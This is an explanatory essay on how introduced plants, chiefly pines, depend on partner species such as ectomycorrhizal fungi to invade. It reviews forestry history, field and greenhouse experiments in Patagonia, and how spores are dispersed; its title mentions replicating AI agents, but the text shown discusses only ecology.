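# Plant invasions that wait for introduced partners, and whether replicating AI agents depend on tools and services in the same way

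## What it means for an invading plant to need a partner

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species beyond its natural range and is complete when the species spreads there without human help. Few introduced plants reach that stage, and some that did first needed another species to arrive. Pines planted in parts of the southern hemisphere barely spread until the fungi that live on their roots arrived. Ornamental figs in Florida made no seed until the wasps that pollinate them arrived. Various insects pollinate yellow star-thistle, a weed of Californian grassland, but it makes more seed where introduced honeybees visit its flowers.

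The pine and the fig could not spread without their partners, while the thistle was already reproducing and its partner helped it reproduce more. Ecologists call the partner in each case a mutualist, meaning a species that benefits another and benefits from it in return.

Charles Darwin had already noticed bees and a robin helping an introduced barberry, but ecologists who later studied how resident species affect newcomers looked mostly at competitors, predators and disease. Richardson, Allsopp and colleagues (2000) made helpful species a research topic in their own right with *Plant invasions*. They reviewed the animals that pollinate introduced plants, the animals that carry their seeds, and the fungi and bacteria on their roots, examining where each had helped an invasion and where its absence had hindered one. They also argued that authorities screening plants before letting them into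 a country would predict invasions better, though still imperfectly, if they took these partners into account.

They concluded that a lack of root fungi had been a major barrier for pines, whereas a shortage of pollinators or seed-carrying animals rarely seemed to hold introduced plants back. Some of the world's worst invaders, they noted, spread only after their root partners had arrived. They also warned that many ecosystems were becoming easier to invade, partly because people keep moving bees, birds, fungi and bacteria that can partner with many kinds of plants to new places. Mutual help among invaders is now called invasional meltdown.

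### From planting to spreading

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) combined the barriers that plant ecologists used to describe invasions with the stages that animal ecologists used. People first transport a species and introduce it somewhere new. The population must then establish itself and spread, and it can fail at either stage. The barriers to establishment are survival and reproduction, and the barriers to spread are dispersal and the growing variety of conditions the species meets as it moves outwards. A plant is naturalised once it sustains itself in the wild over several generations, and invasive once it also spreads away from where people put it.

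Most introduced plants don't get that far. Richardson and Pyšek (2012), in *Naturalization of introduced plants*, found that in regions with complete lists of introduced plants, between 9 and 74 per cent of those plants had naturalised. In Scotland, 77 of 824 species had. They also found that even 50 of the world's most widespread invaders had naturalised without becoming invasive in most of the regions they had reached. Only three were invasive in more than half of their regions, including the shrub *Lantana camara*, which was invasive in 12 of 20. The labels therefore apply to populations, since the same species can be invasive in one country and only naturalised in another.

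A missing partner can stop a plant at any of these barriers. A pine seedling without root fungi gets too little phosphorus and nitrogen from most soils, and stays stunted or dies. A fig without its wasp may live for decades but leave no offspring. Blackburn and colleagues classify a wild population whose members survive but don't reproduce as C1. If no animal eats a bush's berries, its seedlings may still grow well nearby, in which case the bush has naturalised but doesn't spread further.

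A missing partner can make a plant population shrink even when the individual plants look healthy. The population shrinks if plants leave, on average over the long run, fewer than one successor each. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate this condition with a flock of budgerigars on Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, which survived and bred between 1972 and 1975, apparently only because people gave them food and shelter. An introduced plant that sets some seed, but too little to replace itself, is in the same position.

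In their account, a plant spreads by establishing itself repeatedly at new sites. At each site, seedlings have to survive and adults have to set seed, usually in conditions a little less like those where the plant started. A fungus confined to the soil of a plantation can help only the seedlings that come up in or near that soil, so the pines can't spread further unless the fungus does too. Ecologists call this joint spread co-invasion. Co-introduction happens earlier, when human activity brings the plant and its partner to the same region, and the two can arrive decades apart.

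### What each side gets

Ecologists sort relationships between species by the net effect on each side, with a plus for a gain, a minus for a loss and a zero for no effect. Mutualism is (+,+), as when a bee takes nectar and moves pollen, or a fungus takes sugar from a root and supplies phosphorus. Commensalism is (+,0). For example, a burr carried in a sheep's fleece gains transport, and the sheep loses almost nothing. Parasitism is (+,−), as when mistletoe draws water from the branch it grows on.

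The signs can change with conditions. A root fungus that benefits a plant on poor soil may harm it on fertilised soil, where the roots could take up enough phosphorus alone but the fungus still takes sugar. Symbiosis strictly means that two species live in close contact for a long time, whatever the signs, though many writers use it as a synonym for mutualism. Under the strict definition, root fungi are symbionts but bees are not.

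How much a plant needs another species doesn't depend on what that species gains. A plant whose seeds travel only in fleece can't spread without sheep, just as one whose seeds travel only inside birds can't spread without birds. But the benefit to the partner does affect whether its population grows as the plant spreads. A fungus that lives on sugar from pines multiplies as the pines do and helps more pines grow, whereas a plant that spreads by burrs doesn't increase the number of sheep.

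### Needing a partner and lacking one

A partnership is obligate for a species that cannot complete its life cycle without it, and facultative for a species that benefits from it but can manage alone. The same partnership can be obligate for one species and facultative for the other. For example, a weed may be unable to set seed without bees, while the bees can feed on many other flowers.

Whether a species needs a partner is separate from how choosy it is about partners. Specialists accept one partner or a handful, and generalists accept many. A plant that cannot fertilise itself depends completely on pollinators, but if any bee will do, it will find bees almost everywhere. An obligate partnership therefore doesn't by itself mean that a plant will struggle abroad. Richardson and colleagues concluded that generalist insects and birds serve most introduced plants well enough, and treated figs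 and orchids as special cases. A fig needs pollinating and, as a rule, only one kind of wasp can do it, so the fig is held back only in places without that wasp.

Ecologists who study the soil partners of woody invaders list four ways for a plant to avoid being held back by a missing partner. It may not need one. A plant that pollinates itself and spreads its seed by wind, for example, needs none above ground. It may form a novel partnership with a species it never met at home, as pines have in Australia, where cockatoos carry their normally wind-borne seeds. It may use a partner found more or less worldwide. The usual example is the arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow inside the roots of most plants and can partner with many different species. (Remote islands may be an exception, and Richardson and colleagues name the Galápagos as poor in these fungi.) Or the plant may co-invade with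 a partner from its native range.

One plant can combine several of these, since it has several needs. It might pollinate itself, take up whatever fungi are in the soil and have its fruit eaten by a bird from another continent. A plant waits when it has a need that none of the four has yet met. The wait may end when an old partner arrives from home, as with the fig wasps, but Richardson and colleagues found that partnerships in a new region very often involve different species that do much the same job as those in the old one.

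### Precondition, limit or accelerator

"The plant needs its partner" can mean three things, and writers on invasions do not always make clear which they intend. It can mean that the plant does not spread at all without the partner, which makes the partner a precondition. It can mean that the plant spreads anyway but produces fewer individuals or covers less ground, which makes the lack of a partner a limit. Or it can mean that the plant would get just as far alone but take longer, which makes the partner an accelerator.

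A simple model of mutualism helps to show where the lines fall. Let N be the density of the plant and M the density of its partner, held steady for simplicity, and let the plant population change at the rate

dN/dt = rN − aN² + bMN

Here r is the growth rate of a sparse population with no partner, a measures the effect of crowding, and b is the benefit from each unit of partner. If r is negative, the plant dies out alone and can increase from low numbers only when the partner's density, M, is greater than −r/b. With r at −0.1 a year and b at 0.02, M has to exceed 5. The partner is then a precondition, and a few spores or a few bees may not be enough. If r is positive, the plant settles at a density of r/a alone and at (r + bM)/a with the partner, so the partner's absence is a limit. The partner is purely an accelerator, speeding growth without changing the final density, only if that density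 is set by something the partner cannot change, such as the area of suitable ground. The model counts plants in one place and leaves out seed movement, so it fits naturalisation better than spread.

To show that a partner is a precondition for invasion, the plant has to fail without the partner and succeed when somebody adds it, with nothing else changed. For a fungal partner, a good trial sows the same seed in soil with and without the fungus, in the same year and climate. In principle, a single population that spreads without the partner refutes the claim, but a resident partner, meaning one that was in the region before the plant arrived, may be providing the same service unnoticed. The plant would then need the service, but not specifically from the partner being tested.

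A partner limits a plant if the plant's shortfall shrinks when the partner's service increases. Researchers can test this, for example, by brushing extra pollen onto flowers by hand and counting the additional seeds. But where seedlings already fill every gap in the turf, even doubling the seed crop may not change the number of adult plants.

Accelerators are the hardest to demonstrate, because the records have to run long enough for the slower population to catch up, and field trials tend to last a season or a few years. If seedlings grow larger over two summers in soil with added fungus, the result is compatible with all three claims and does not establish the strongest.

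Plants also fail for reasons other than a missing partner. Richardson and Pyšek found good evidence that climate matching, the similarity between the climate a plant comes from and the one it arrives in, is the main factor in where introduced species establish. The number of plants or seeds that people bring in also matters, as does time. Many invaders go through a lag phase, a period of small numbers and little movement before they begin to spread. A tree that takes ten years to bear seed can have a long lag phase even when all its partners are present.

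This means that early failure followed by later success, the most natural-looking evidence that something arrived in between, is weaker than it seems. Blackburn and colleagues mention two species that took hold where earlier introductions had failed. One is the pine in the fynbos, the shrubland of South Africa's Cape, which fits the idea of a missing fungus. The other is the starling in New York, whose earlier failures nobody attributes to a missing fungus.

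The effect of seed supply is especially hard to separate from the effect of fungi in pines. Foresters who plant on a large scale tend to bring in the fungi too, on the roots of nursery trees or in the soil around them. Pines would therefore spread mostly where fungi had been introduced, even if the amount of seed were the only cause of their spread.

Choosing comparisons carefully can correct some of this. Blackburn and colleagues insist on comparing successes only with failures at the same stage. In South Africa, the black wattle, an Australian acacia, has invaded large parts of the country. People have also grown the Bacchus Marsh wattle there, but nobody has recorded it as naturalised. Comparing the two would reveal little about why some naturalised wattles spread and others don't, because the Bacchus Marsh wattle never reached the naturalised stage.

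Comparing one species across several regions is better, since the plant's own traits stay roughly the same. The editors of New Phytologist, a plant science journal, call each invasion an independent natural experiment on broken, new and restored partnerships between plants and fungi. That somewhat overstates their independence, because regions differ in climate, planting history and resident species all at once, and a comparison can't easily separate the effects of these differences. Isolating the partner's effect requires an experiment that adds or removes the partner and keeps everything else the same.

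For a long time, few people ran experiments to test whether an invading plant needs a partner. In its summary of a 2014 review of the subject by Anna Traveset and David Richardson, the Centre for Invasion Biology at Stellenbosch University said that most insights had come from observation and that the field needed more manipulative experiments. Ecologists have done such experiments on pines, among other groups.

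## Why pines failed to spread without fungi from home

Pines grow naturally almost only in the northern hemisphere. European settlers and later forestry departments planted them across the southern hemisphere, often from seed, which did not always bring along the fungi that live on pine roots. Foresters thus unintentionally tested many times whether pines could grow without these fungi. Ecologists have since repeated the test with controlled comparisons, notably in Patagonia, and have identified the fungi on the roots of pines that are spreading.

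### How a root and a fungus join

The partnership is an ectomycorrhiza, in which a fungus sheathes the tip of a tree root. It starts when a hypha, a fungal thread much finer than a hair, touches one of a seedling's short side roots. The hypha may have grown from a spore in the soil or from the roots of a neighbouring tree. It branches over the root tip and builds a compact layer called the mantle. From the mantle, some hyphae grow outwards into the soil. Others grow inwards between the cells of the root's outer tissue, forming a mesh called the Hartig net. Unlike the hyphae of arbuscular fungi, they normally don't enter the cells.

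The tree and the fungus exchange sugar and nutrients in the Hartig net, where hyphae and root cells press against each other over a large area. The tree supplies sugar made in its needles. The fungus can't make its own, and most ectomycorrhizal species grow and fruit only while attached to living roots. In return, the fungus supplies phosphorus, nitrogen and water.

A fungus can gather nutrients using less tissue than a root, mainly because its threads, called hyphae, are so thin. A fine pine root is roughly half a millimetre across, about 100 times as wide as a hypha. For a given length, volume increases with the square of width, so the tissue in one centimetre of root would make about 100 metres of hypha. The extra length matters most for phosphorus, which barely moves through soil, so a root soon takes up what is close to it and then has to grow to reach more.

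A pine seedling lives at first on the reserves in its seed. Mikola's *Afforestation of treeless areas*, written after visits to 22 countries for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes how slash pine and Caribbean pine seedlings in nurseries turn yellow a few weeks after they germinate. They become green again and start to grow when the first mycorrhizas form. Monterey pine acquires its fungi sooner and seldom turns yellow.

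A seedling without a suitable fungus stays short of nutrients. Mikola thought the fungus helped most by improving the tree's water supply, and that a seedling without one at the start of its first dry season would die. This would explain why foresters had the most trouble in regions with a marked dry season. In wetter places, a seedling can survive longer without a fungus, which gives a stray spore more time to reach it.

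People can keep a pine seedling without mycorrhizal fungi alive for a while by watering and feeding it. Without that help, pines lacking the fungi rarely survive beyond a year or two, according to *A single ectomycorrhizal fungal species can enable a Pinus invasion* (Hayward, Horton and colleagues, 2015). The partnership is therefore obligate for pines in the wild.

### Why local fungi seldom helped

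The southern hemisphere's native ectomycorrhizal fungi live on certain native trees and are scarce or absent where those trees don't grow. Southern beeches are the only widespread ectomycorrhizal trees native to southern South America, according to *Co-invasive ectomycorrhizal fungi alter native soil fungal communities* (Mujic, Policelli and colleagues, 2023). The arbuscular fungi that most other plants use can't build a mantle or a Hartig net on a pine root. A pine seed may therefore land in grassland or steppe where the soil has plenty of fungi but none that can form ectomycorrhizas with its roots.

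Pines may have few compatible fungi available even when they grow beside native ectomycorrhizal trees. Policelli, García and colleagues (2020) compared the root fungi of native and invading trees and found only one fungus in common. Experiments in Nigeria in the 1960s also suggested that fungi from savanna and rainforest did not readily colonise pines.

However, Mikola reported that eucalypt forest soils in South Australia contained some native fungi able to form mycorrhizas with Monterey pine, though perhaps at low density. Mikola also thought that most ectomycorrhizal fungi were not very host-specific. Local fungi might colonise a newly introduced pine first, until fungi better suited to pines arrived and replaced them. Nearly all the mushrooms that foresters saw in pine plantations abroad were northern hemisphere species, which fits this account. A local fungus might therefore colonise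 a pine without helping it much.

### Plantings that failed until somebody added soil

Mikola wrote that in many countries, early attempts to introduce pines failed repeatedly until somebody brought in the fungi. Nursery workers usually used soil dug from beneath healthy pines. They spread it one or two centimetres deep over a seedbed and mixed it in, or made it 10 to 20 per cent of their potting mixture. The soil served as inoculum, which means it contained spores, hyphae or colonised root fragments that could start the partnership on a new root.

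Mikola found the evidence from remote islands the most convincing, and named Fiji, Trinidad and Puerto Rico. The forester C. B. Briscoe had reported early results of inoculating pines in Puerto Rico in 1959. Few spores reach such islands on the wind or by accident, so an uninoculated planting there is more likely to be free of the fungi. Mikola gives no survival figures for the island plantings, so they are better evidence that inoculation mattered than of how much it mattered.

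The history is less consistent on the mainlands. In Western Australia, S. L. Kessell argued in 1927 that certain pines depended on a "biological soil factor". Foresters there inoculated their nurseries with soil and with large quantities of crushed fruiting bodies of *Rhizopogon luteolus*, a fungus that partners with pines. But the soil for the first inoculation came from an old nursery or a shelterbelt where pines were already growing, apparently without having been inoculated. Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, introduced pines in 1900 and had several thriving plantations in the following decades, although foresters began inoculating only in 1928. South Africa and Chile reported no problems from missing fungi.

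Mikola wrote that whenever anyone examined the roots of such trees, they found mycorrhizas. He was replying to foresters who took these successes as proof that pines could do without fungi. The fungi had probably arrived unnoticed in the pots of living trees that settlers and botanical gardens imported, in some cases two or three hundred years earlier. From there, spores could drift to new nurseries or travel in the soil on boots, tools and car tyres. Spores may also have arrived on imported seed, though nobody had proved it.

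This reply could become circular if every pine that succeeded were taken as evidence that fungi had arrived unnoticed. Examining roots avoids this, because a thriving wild pine without mycorrhizas would have refuted the claim, and nobody had found one. However, roots can't show when the fungi arrived. The written record is also poor, partly because quarantine rules banned or restricted the import of untreated soil and people in several areas first brought in inoculum illegally.

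Genetic evidence now fills part of the gap for South Africa. For *Equipped for success* (2026), Nickles, Stokes and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 24 fly agarics (*Amanita muscaria*), the red mushrooms with white spots that often grow under pines. Nine came from South African plantations and the others from Europe, Australia and California. All nine belonged to a European lineage that people have also introduced to Australia and Colombia. They were about 30 per cent less genetically diverse than the European mushrooms, as expected if a limited number of founders had arrived. The oldest South African herbarium specimen dates from 1874 and came from under pines in Cape Town.

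The early arrival of at least one pine fungus helps explain why South African foresters had so little trouble. Drawing on Mikola's 1970 review, Nickles and colleagues report that South Africa then supplied soil to Zimbabwe and Kenya, and that three tons of soil from the Transvaal helped establish plantations in Swaziland, now Eswatini. In 1967, the fly agaric was among the most common mushrooms in one of Swaziland's pine forests.

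The South African fly agarics now grow with pines from Mexico and California, so a pine's fungus need not come from the pine's own home. A pine can take up a fungus from another continent if that fungus already grows with pines. The fungus seems to have changed little in South Africa, since Nickles and colleagues found 215 of 273 families of chemical compounds in mushrooms from every region they tested and only 13 that were unique to South Africa. However, their nine South African genomes came from two districts of KwaZulu-Natal, and they traced where the fungus came from but did not measure how much it helps the trees.

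Some of the strongest evidence in Mikola's survey comes from comparing seedlings within a single nursery, where seed, weather and care were the same for every plant. In a new, uninoculated nursery at West Kilimanjaro in Tanzania, fungi had colonised a few spots by chance. The seedlings in those spots were green and growing fast, and the green patches were spreading. Richer soil could also produce patches of green seedlings, but those patches would be unlikely to expand.

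Indonesian foresters produced the same effect on purpose. They planted "mother trees", seedlings that already had mycorrhizas, a metre apart in the nursery beds, and the next year set young seedlings around them at ten-centimetre spacing. The green colour spread outwards from the mother trees, and within two years the whole bed had enough fungus that the foresters no longer needed the mother trees. With one species, *Pinus merkusii*, mother trees worked where soil from pine plantations had failed.

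Cypresses grew well in many countries while pine trials were failing there. Cypresses use the widespread arbuscular fungi, and according to African nursery manuals they did not need inoculation. Their success makes it less likely that bad nursery practice or sites unsuitable for trees in general killed the pines, though pines and cypresses also differ in other ways.

Adding soil does not isolate the effect of the missing fungi, because soil also contains nutrients, bacteria and other fungi that might help a seedling. Mikola knew of cases where mycorrhizas formed after foresters had only made the soil more acidic or added organic matter, so suitable fungi must already have been present but inactive. Some failures blamed on a missing fungus may therefore have been caused by soil conditions.

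Adding a single fungus grown in a laboratory avoids most of this ambiguity. Argentina's agricultural institute sent new nurseries flasks containing three or four species, and twenty flasks were enough for 500 square metres of beds. Trials with such cultures elsewhere gave mixed results, and Mikola suspected that failures were underreported because scientists prefer to publish successes.

Later trials compared ways of adding the fungus. In the high country of New Zealand's South Island, Davis, Grace and Horrell (1996) sowed pines and Douglas fir, also in the pine family, in depleted grassland. Douglas fir developed more mycorrhizas when they drilled its seed into the ground with soil from an existing stand. For pines, coating the seed with fungal spores seemed to work better than adding soil, although the coating helped black pine less than it helped Monterey pine.

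Together, the plantings are good evidence that pines need fungi to establish, but they provide much less evidence about spread. A nursery seedling already has its fungus when foresters plant it out, whereas a seed that blows half a kilometre from a plantation has to encounter one where it lands.

### Isla Victoria

Ecologists could study that second step on Isla Victoria, a forested island of about 3,700 hectares in an Argentine lake. The national park opened a forestry station there in 1925 to test trees from abroad, and planting continued until about 1940. The station planted about 135 introduced species, including 21 species of pine. Many of them had become invasive in Australia, New Zealand or South Africa.

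Pines did not spread on the island, at least not on the same scale as elsewhere. Relva and Nuñez (2014), in *Factores que facilitan y retrasan la invasión de coníferas exóticas*, describe a survey of 28.73 hectares of native forest between 100 metres and one kilometre from the plantations. The survey found 1,637 introduced trees, about 57 per hectare, and more than nine-tenths were under three metres tall. There were few at half a kilometre and none beyond a kilometre. Only a few species had become invasive, and they were dense only near the plantations.

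Nuñez, Horton and Simberloff (2008), in *Lack of mutualisms as barrier for Pinaceae invasion*, tested whether a lack of fungi was holding the trees back. They grew seedlings in the field and in a greenhouse, using soil from near the plantations and from far away, with and without added fungal inoculum. They also used DNA to identify the fungi on the roots. They published the full study in 2009.

In the greenhouse, seedlings in distant soil grew three times as much with added inoculum as without it. The field experiments gave similar results. Without added inoculum, soil from near the plantations produced about four times as many colonised seedlings as distant soil, and five times as many species of fungus. Adding inoculum raised both a seedling's chance of being colonised and the number of fungal species on its roots.

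The greenhouse comparison is the most informative part because it used the same distant soil with and without inoculum. Comparing distant soil with soil near a plantation would have mixed the effect of the fungi with many others, such as those of shade and decades of fallen needles. The greenhouse also kept out deer and seed-eating animals. So the threefold difference can't be due to distant soil being too poor for pines or to animals eating the seedlings.

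The experiment also suggests that local fungi may not be enough. Southern beech, which has its own ectomycorrhizal fungi, dominates much of the island's forest, so the distant soil probably had plenty of native fungi. Seedlings still grew much better when the researchers added inoculum.

The experiments don't establish that pines can't spread without more fungi. Some seedlings in distant soil did acquire fungi, including *Suillus luteus*, a common partner of pines, and the researchers wrote that the shortage "may be retarding the invasion". A short trial of seedling growth can't show whether the invasion requires fungi, is limited by their scarcity or is only sped up by them, and a seedling that grows three times faster in a pot may still die in the shade of a beech.

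Other things could keep the trees close to the plantations. Fewer seeds land further away. Policelli, Bruns and colleagues (2019) note in *Suilloid fungi as global drivers of pine invasions* that pines tolerate shade badly and typically invade open ground, while most of Isla Victoria is forest. The survey gives weak evidence of this too, since almost 93 per cent of the trees it counted were juniper or Douglas fir, which copes with shade better than most pines do. Juniper, a member of the cypress family, doesn't need ectomycorrhizal fungi, so a lack of them can't explain why it has stayed near the plantations.

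The same group tested some of these alternatives. In *Propagule pressure hypothesis not supported by an 80-year experiment*, Nuñez, Moretti and Simberloff reported that the species planted in the largest numbers on the island had not spread the most. This is evidence against the idea that the supply of seeds and seedlings decided which species invaded. In a later summary, *Multiple hypotheses explain Pinaceae invasion on Isla Victoria, Argentina*, Nuñez (2011) concluded that heavy seed predation and the lack of suitable fungi might both be impeding the trees, while grazing by introduced deer seemed to help them. Nuñez thought the species' traits played only a minor role.

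*Taller trees with higher seed output are more likely to invade*, a more recent analysis of the 45 members of the pine family planted there, puts more weight on traits. It reports that height and seed production help to separate the species that spread from those that didn't. The two findings about seed are compatible, because the number of trees that foresters planted is separate from the number of seeds each tree sheds. But the newer result makes it harder to treat the missing fungi as the main reason the invasion stalled. Their absence was one of several things that slowed it, and the only one whose effect on growth the greenhouse experiment isolated.

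### How many fungi a pine needs

In its native range, a forest of ectomycorrhizal trees can contain several hundred species of these fungi. If an invading pine needed nearly that many, a shortage of fungi would be a major barrier to its spread. Hayward and colleagues looked for the minimum number needed at a site near Coyhaique, in Chilean Patagonia, where lodgepole pine is spreading into open steppe from a plantation established around 1981. As far as they knew, nobody had deliberately introduced fungi, yet the pines had reached densities of up to 10,000 trees per hectare within 100 metres of the plantation.

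The team dug up roots from 104 pines, 25 of them inside the plantation and 79 along two lines running outwards for about 800 metres. They collected about 20 centimetres of fine root from each tree, sorted the root tips by appearance and identified the fungi from their DNA. Of 445 root tips, 296 gave a usable result, and these came from 71 trees.

They found four species of fungus. The total stopped rising well before they finished sampling, so they probably missed few. Outside the plantation, *Suillus luteus* was on every tree from which they identified fungi, except the five closest to the edge. Two of the other fungi never appeared more than 400 metres out, and far from the plantation the third grew on only two neighbouring trees. Beyond 250 metres, the great majority of trees had only *Suillus luteus*.

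The researchers concluded that a single fungal species can be enough to enable an invasion. The evidence is strong for individual trees, because many had survived on the steppe with apparently only one fungal partner. A 20-centimetre root sample could miss a rare second fungus, but repeated samples are unlikely to have missed it on many distant trees while readily finding it closer to the plantation. The evidence is less direct for the invasion as a whole. All four fungi were present in the plantation that supplied the seed, and the researchers did not follow the distant trees over time but inferred that they could reach reproductive age with *Suillus luteus* alone. A survey also can't show what would have happened without that fungus.

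Still, the finding makes the barrier to invasion look lower, because pines can invade much more easily if they can begin with a single partner. As an invented example, suppose that four suitable fungi each have an independent one-in-ten chance of reaching a new plantation. If pines needed all four, the chance of having them would be one in 10,000. If any one of the four would do, the chance would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If only *Suillus luteus* would do, it would be 10 per cent.

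Other fungi may then follow. Many ectomycorrhizal species lack long-lived spores in soil, and they can colonise only where trees are already growing. Hayward and colleagues suggest that *Suillus luteus* allows the first pines to establish and that these pines then support the other fungi. If so, a rich fungal community would be a result of the invasion rather than a condition for it. They also warn that the finding doesn't extend to every fungus. With a fungus that spreads poorly, pines might invade more slowly, or not at all unless other fungi came too.

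### The case for suilloid fungi

*Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* are suilloid fungi, which partner mostly with the pine family. Policelli and colleagues searched the literature and found 12 studies, from six countries, that had identified the fungi on the roots of invading pines. In every study, the pines had at least one suilloid partner, while the other fungi varied from place to place. In several, suilloid fungi were the only fungi, or among the very few, on the trees furthest out.

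| Place | Pine | Distance from plantation | Fungi on the roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyhaique, Chile | Lodgepole pine | More than 750 m | *Suillus luteus* only |
| North-west Patagonia, Argentina | Ponderosa pine | 400 m | *Rhizopogon* only |
| Córdoba mountains, Argentina | Slash pine | More than 6 km | *Suillus granulatus* only |
| Hawaii and Maui, wild trees | Four species | More than 250 m | Two *Suillus* species and two other fungi |
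| Hawaii and Maui, seedlings grown in collected soil | Monterey pine | 1 km | *Suillus luteus* and *Rhizopogon rubescens* |

The Hawaiian work is a useful check on Coyhaique because the islands have a different climate, several species of pine and many more introduced fungi. In a 2013 paper, Nicole Hynson and colleagues reported 24 ectomycorrhizal species from 520 samples, including 18 on pines growing outside plantations. As at Coyhaique, the number of species fell with distance, to four beyond 250 metres. Suilloid fungi were among those four, but the wild trees furthest out had other partners too.

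Policelli and colleagues attribute the pattern to five traits. Suilloid spores travel long distances, mammals eat the fruiting bodies and deposit the spores elsewhere, and the spores survive in soil for years. The fungi also colonise new roots quickly, and their hyphae forage far from the root. These traits matter most at the edge of an invasion, because a seedling on open ground depends on spores. Inside an established stand, a seedling can pick up fungi from hyphae growing on its neighbours' roots.

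They conclude that suilloid fungi "uniquely drive pine invasion in the absence of other" ectomycorrhizal fungi. Twelve studies of this kind can't support so strong a claim. Fungi that disperse well will turn up on the furthest trees whether or not they are better partners than the rest. Two of the studies didn't examine the edge of the invasion, and on Isla Victoria other fungi were present in distant soil alongside *Suillus luteus*. There are also very few places to study how pines spread without suilloid fungi, because these fungi have reached almost every region where people have planted pines. A direct test would plant seedlings in fungus-free ground with a suilloid partner, another compatible fungus, or no fungus, and follow them until they set seed.

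The narrower claim has stronger support. Suilloid fungi are the partners most likely to be present already where a pine seed lands, and at Coyhaique one of them was apparently enough for pines to spread.

*Pine-fungal co-invasion alters whole-ecosystem properties of a native eucalypt forest* (Vietorisz, Nash and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer picture of how far introduced fungi can spread through a forest. The study took place in a eucalypt wood in New South Wales, where Monterey pines had been seeding in from a plantation dating from the 1960s. The researchers sampled soil, roots and leaf litter around nine pines and nine eucalypts, all less than 200 metres from the plantation. Introduced *Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* were as common around the eucalypts as around the pines. The 12 fungi that the researchers could confirm as native were scarce and patchy, although some occurred around pines.

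They couldn't tell whether the suilloid fungi had formed working mycorrhizas with the eucalypts or were only growing on or near their roots. Either way, a pine seedling that came up beside a eucalypt in that wood would probably meet a suitable fungus. In their 2020 comparison of native and invading trees, Policelli and colleagues also found introduced fungi in soil that the invading trees had not yet reached.

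The topsoil under the Australian pines was also drier and had less diverse bacteria than the soil under eucalypts. Larger pines had drier soil and fewer species of ectomycorrhizal fungus beneath them. Total nitrogen and phosphorus were about the same under both trees. Because the pines and their fungi had arrived together, Vietorisz and colleagues could not separate their effects. They also had no uninvaded woodland for comparison, so any change that had already spread through the whole stand, as the suilloid fungi had, would not show up as a difference between the two kinds of tree.

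## How a tree and its fungus spread together

A pine seed and the fungus its seedling will need travel separately. The seed has a thin wing and travels mostly on the wind. The fungus spreads as spores, which may also drift on the wind, pass through an animal's gut or move in soil that people carry. A new pine can grow only where a seed lands within reach of living spores or of fungal threads from another tree's roots. How far pines can invade therefore depends on how quickly both seeds and spores become scarcer with distance.

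Pine seeds become scarcer quickly with distance from a plantation. Moyano, Chiuffo and colleagues (2019), in *The interplay between propagule pressure, seed predation and ectomycorrhizal fungi*, used published measurements of ponderosa pine to estimate that about 100 seeds fall on each square metre at the plantation's edge, 50 at 25 metres, 10 at 100 metres and 2 at 200 metres. Fungal spores are harder to track because they are microscopic and because a spore is useful to a pine only if it is alive, belongs to a suitable species and ends up next to a root.

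### Wind, animals and moved soil

A mushroom drops its spores from the underside of its cap. The mechanism that flicks them off is powerful for its size, but the energy dissipates quickly and probably does little to carry spores beyond the cap (Horton 2017, *Spore Dispersal in Ectomycorrhizal Fungi at Fine and Regional Scales*).

In *95% of basidiospores fall within 1 m of the cap*, Galante, Horton and Swaney (2011) measured how far spores travel from the mushrooms of six ectomycorrhizal species, two of them *Suillus*. They laid microscope slides along lines running 60 centimetres out from the mushrooms and counted the spores that stuck. The number of spores fell exponentially with distance, and the fitted model put 95 per cent of them within 58 centimetres of the cap. Smaller spores and those from taller mushrooms travelled farther.

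The other 5 per cent matter most for an invasion, and slides so close to a mushroom provide little information about them. If the same exponential curve held further out, only about one spore in 10²² would get beyond ten metres, effectively none. Yet *Suillus luteus* was growing on pines more than 750 metres from the plantation at Coyhaique. Some spores must therefore travel in stronger air currents than those around the slides, or by another route.

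Far from a source, spores are patchy as well as sparse. Peay and Bruns (2014) trapped spores across a coastal landscape and set out seedlings with sterile roots beside the traps. The mix of spores varied widely between places and over time, partly by chance, and this affected which fungi colonised the seedlings and how well the seedlings grew. Two seeds that land equally far from a plantation can therefore have quite different prospects.

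*Rhizopogon* relies much less on wind. It fruits underground, in lumps like small truffles, and doesn't shoot its spores into the air. The lumps' smell attracts mammals, which dig them up, eat them and later deposit the spores in dung. *Exotic Mammals Disperse Exotic Fungi That Promote Invasion by Exotic Trees* (Nuñez, Hayward and colleagues, 2013) cites a count of up to 100 million spores in a gram of deer dung. Spores carried by wind get sparser with distance, so a distant seedling may receive too few to form a mycorrhiza. An animal can deposit a dense packet of them just as far away.

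People also move spores in concentrated form and over much longer distances. Foresters carried fungi across oceans when they took soil to new nurseries. Zenni, Dickie and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* that such efforts to introduce and improve fungi for forestry may have made trees substantially more invasive.

### What boar and deer carried

Nuñez and colleagues tested the animal route on Isla Victoria, where they had earlier found too few fungi in soil far from the plantations. They collected fresh dung from wild boar and introduced deer in native forest, less than 200 metres from the plantations. They sanded off the outer millimetre, in case spores had landed there after the animal left, and ground up the rest. In a greenhouse, they sowed ponderosa pine and Douglas fir in sterilised soil and added five millilitres of dung to each pot. They used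 40 pots for each combination of animal and tree, plus 40 control pots with sterilised dung.

After nine months, fungi had colonised 13 of the 40 ponderosa pines and 15 of the 40 Douglas firs grown with boar dung. With deer dung, the numbers were 7 and 6. These figures count dead seedlings as uncolonised, and Nuñez and colleagues summarise them as about 30 per cent for boar and 15 per cent for deer. No control seedling had any ectomycorrhizal fungi, so the fungi came from the dung rather than the greenhouse.

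DNA from the root tips revealed seven species of fungus, none of them native to the region. About 70 per cent of the identifications were *Rhizopogon*, as expected of a fungus that mammals dig up. *Suillus luteus*, which fruits above ground, was on five seedlings.

Native mammals probably carry few of these fungi near the plantations. The team set 100 traps there for nine days and caught one mouse, while the same method caught about 27 a day in a mainland forest a kilometre from the island. The island's native dwarf deer has become very rare and lives elsewhere on the island.

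The dung of both introduced animals therefore contained living fungi that suited both trees. These results do not show how much further the trees have spread as a result. All the dung came from near the plantations, the seedlings grew in sterile soil without competing fungi, and the researchers did not measure wind dispersal or seedling survival in the field.

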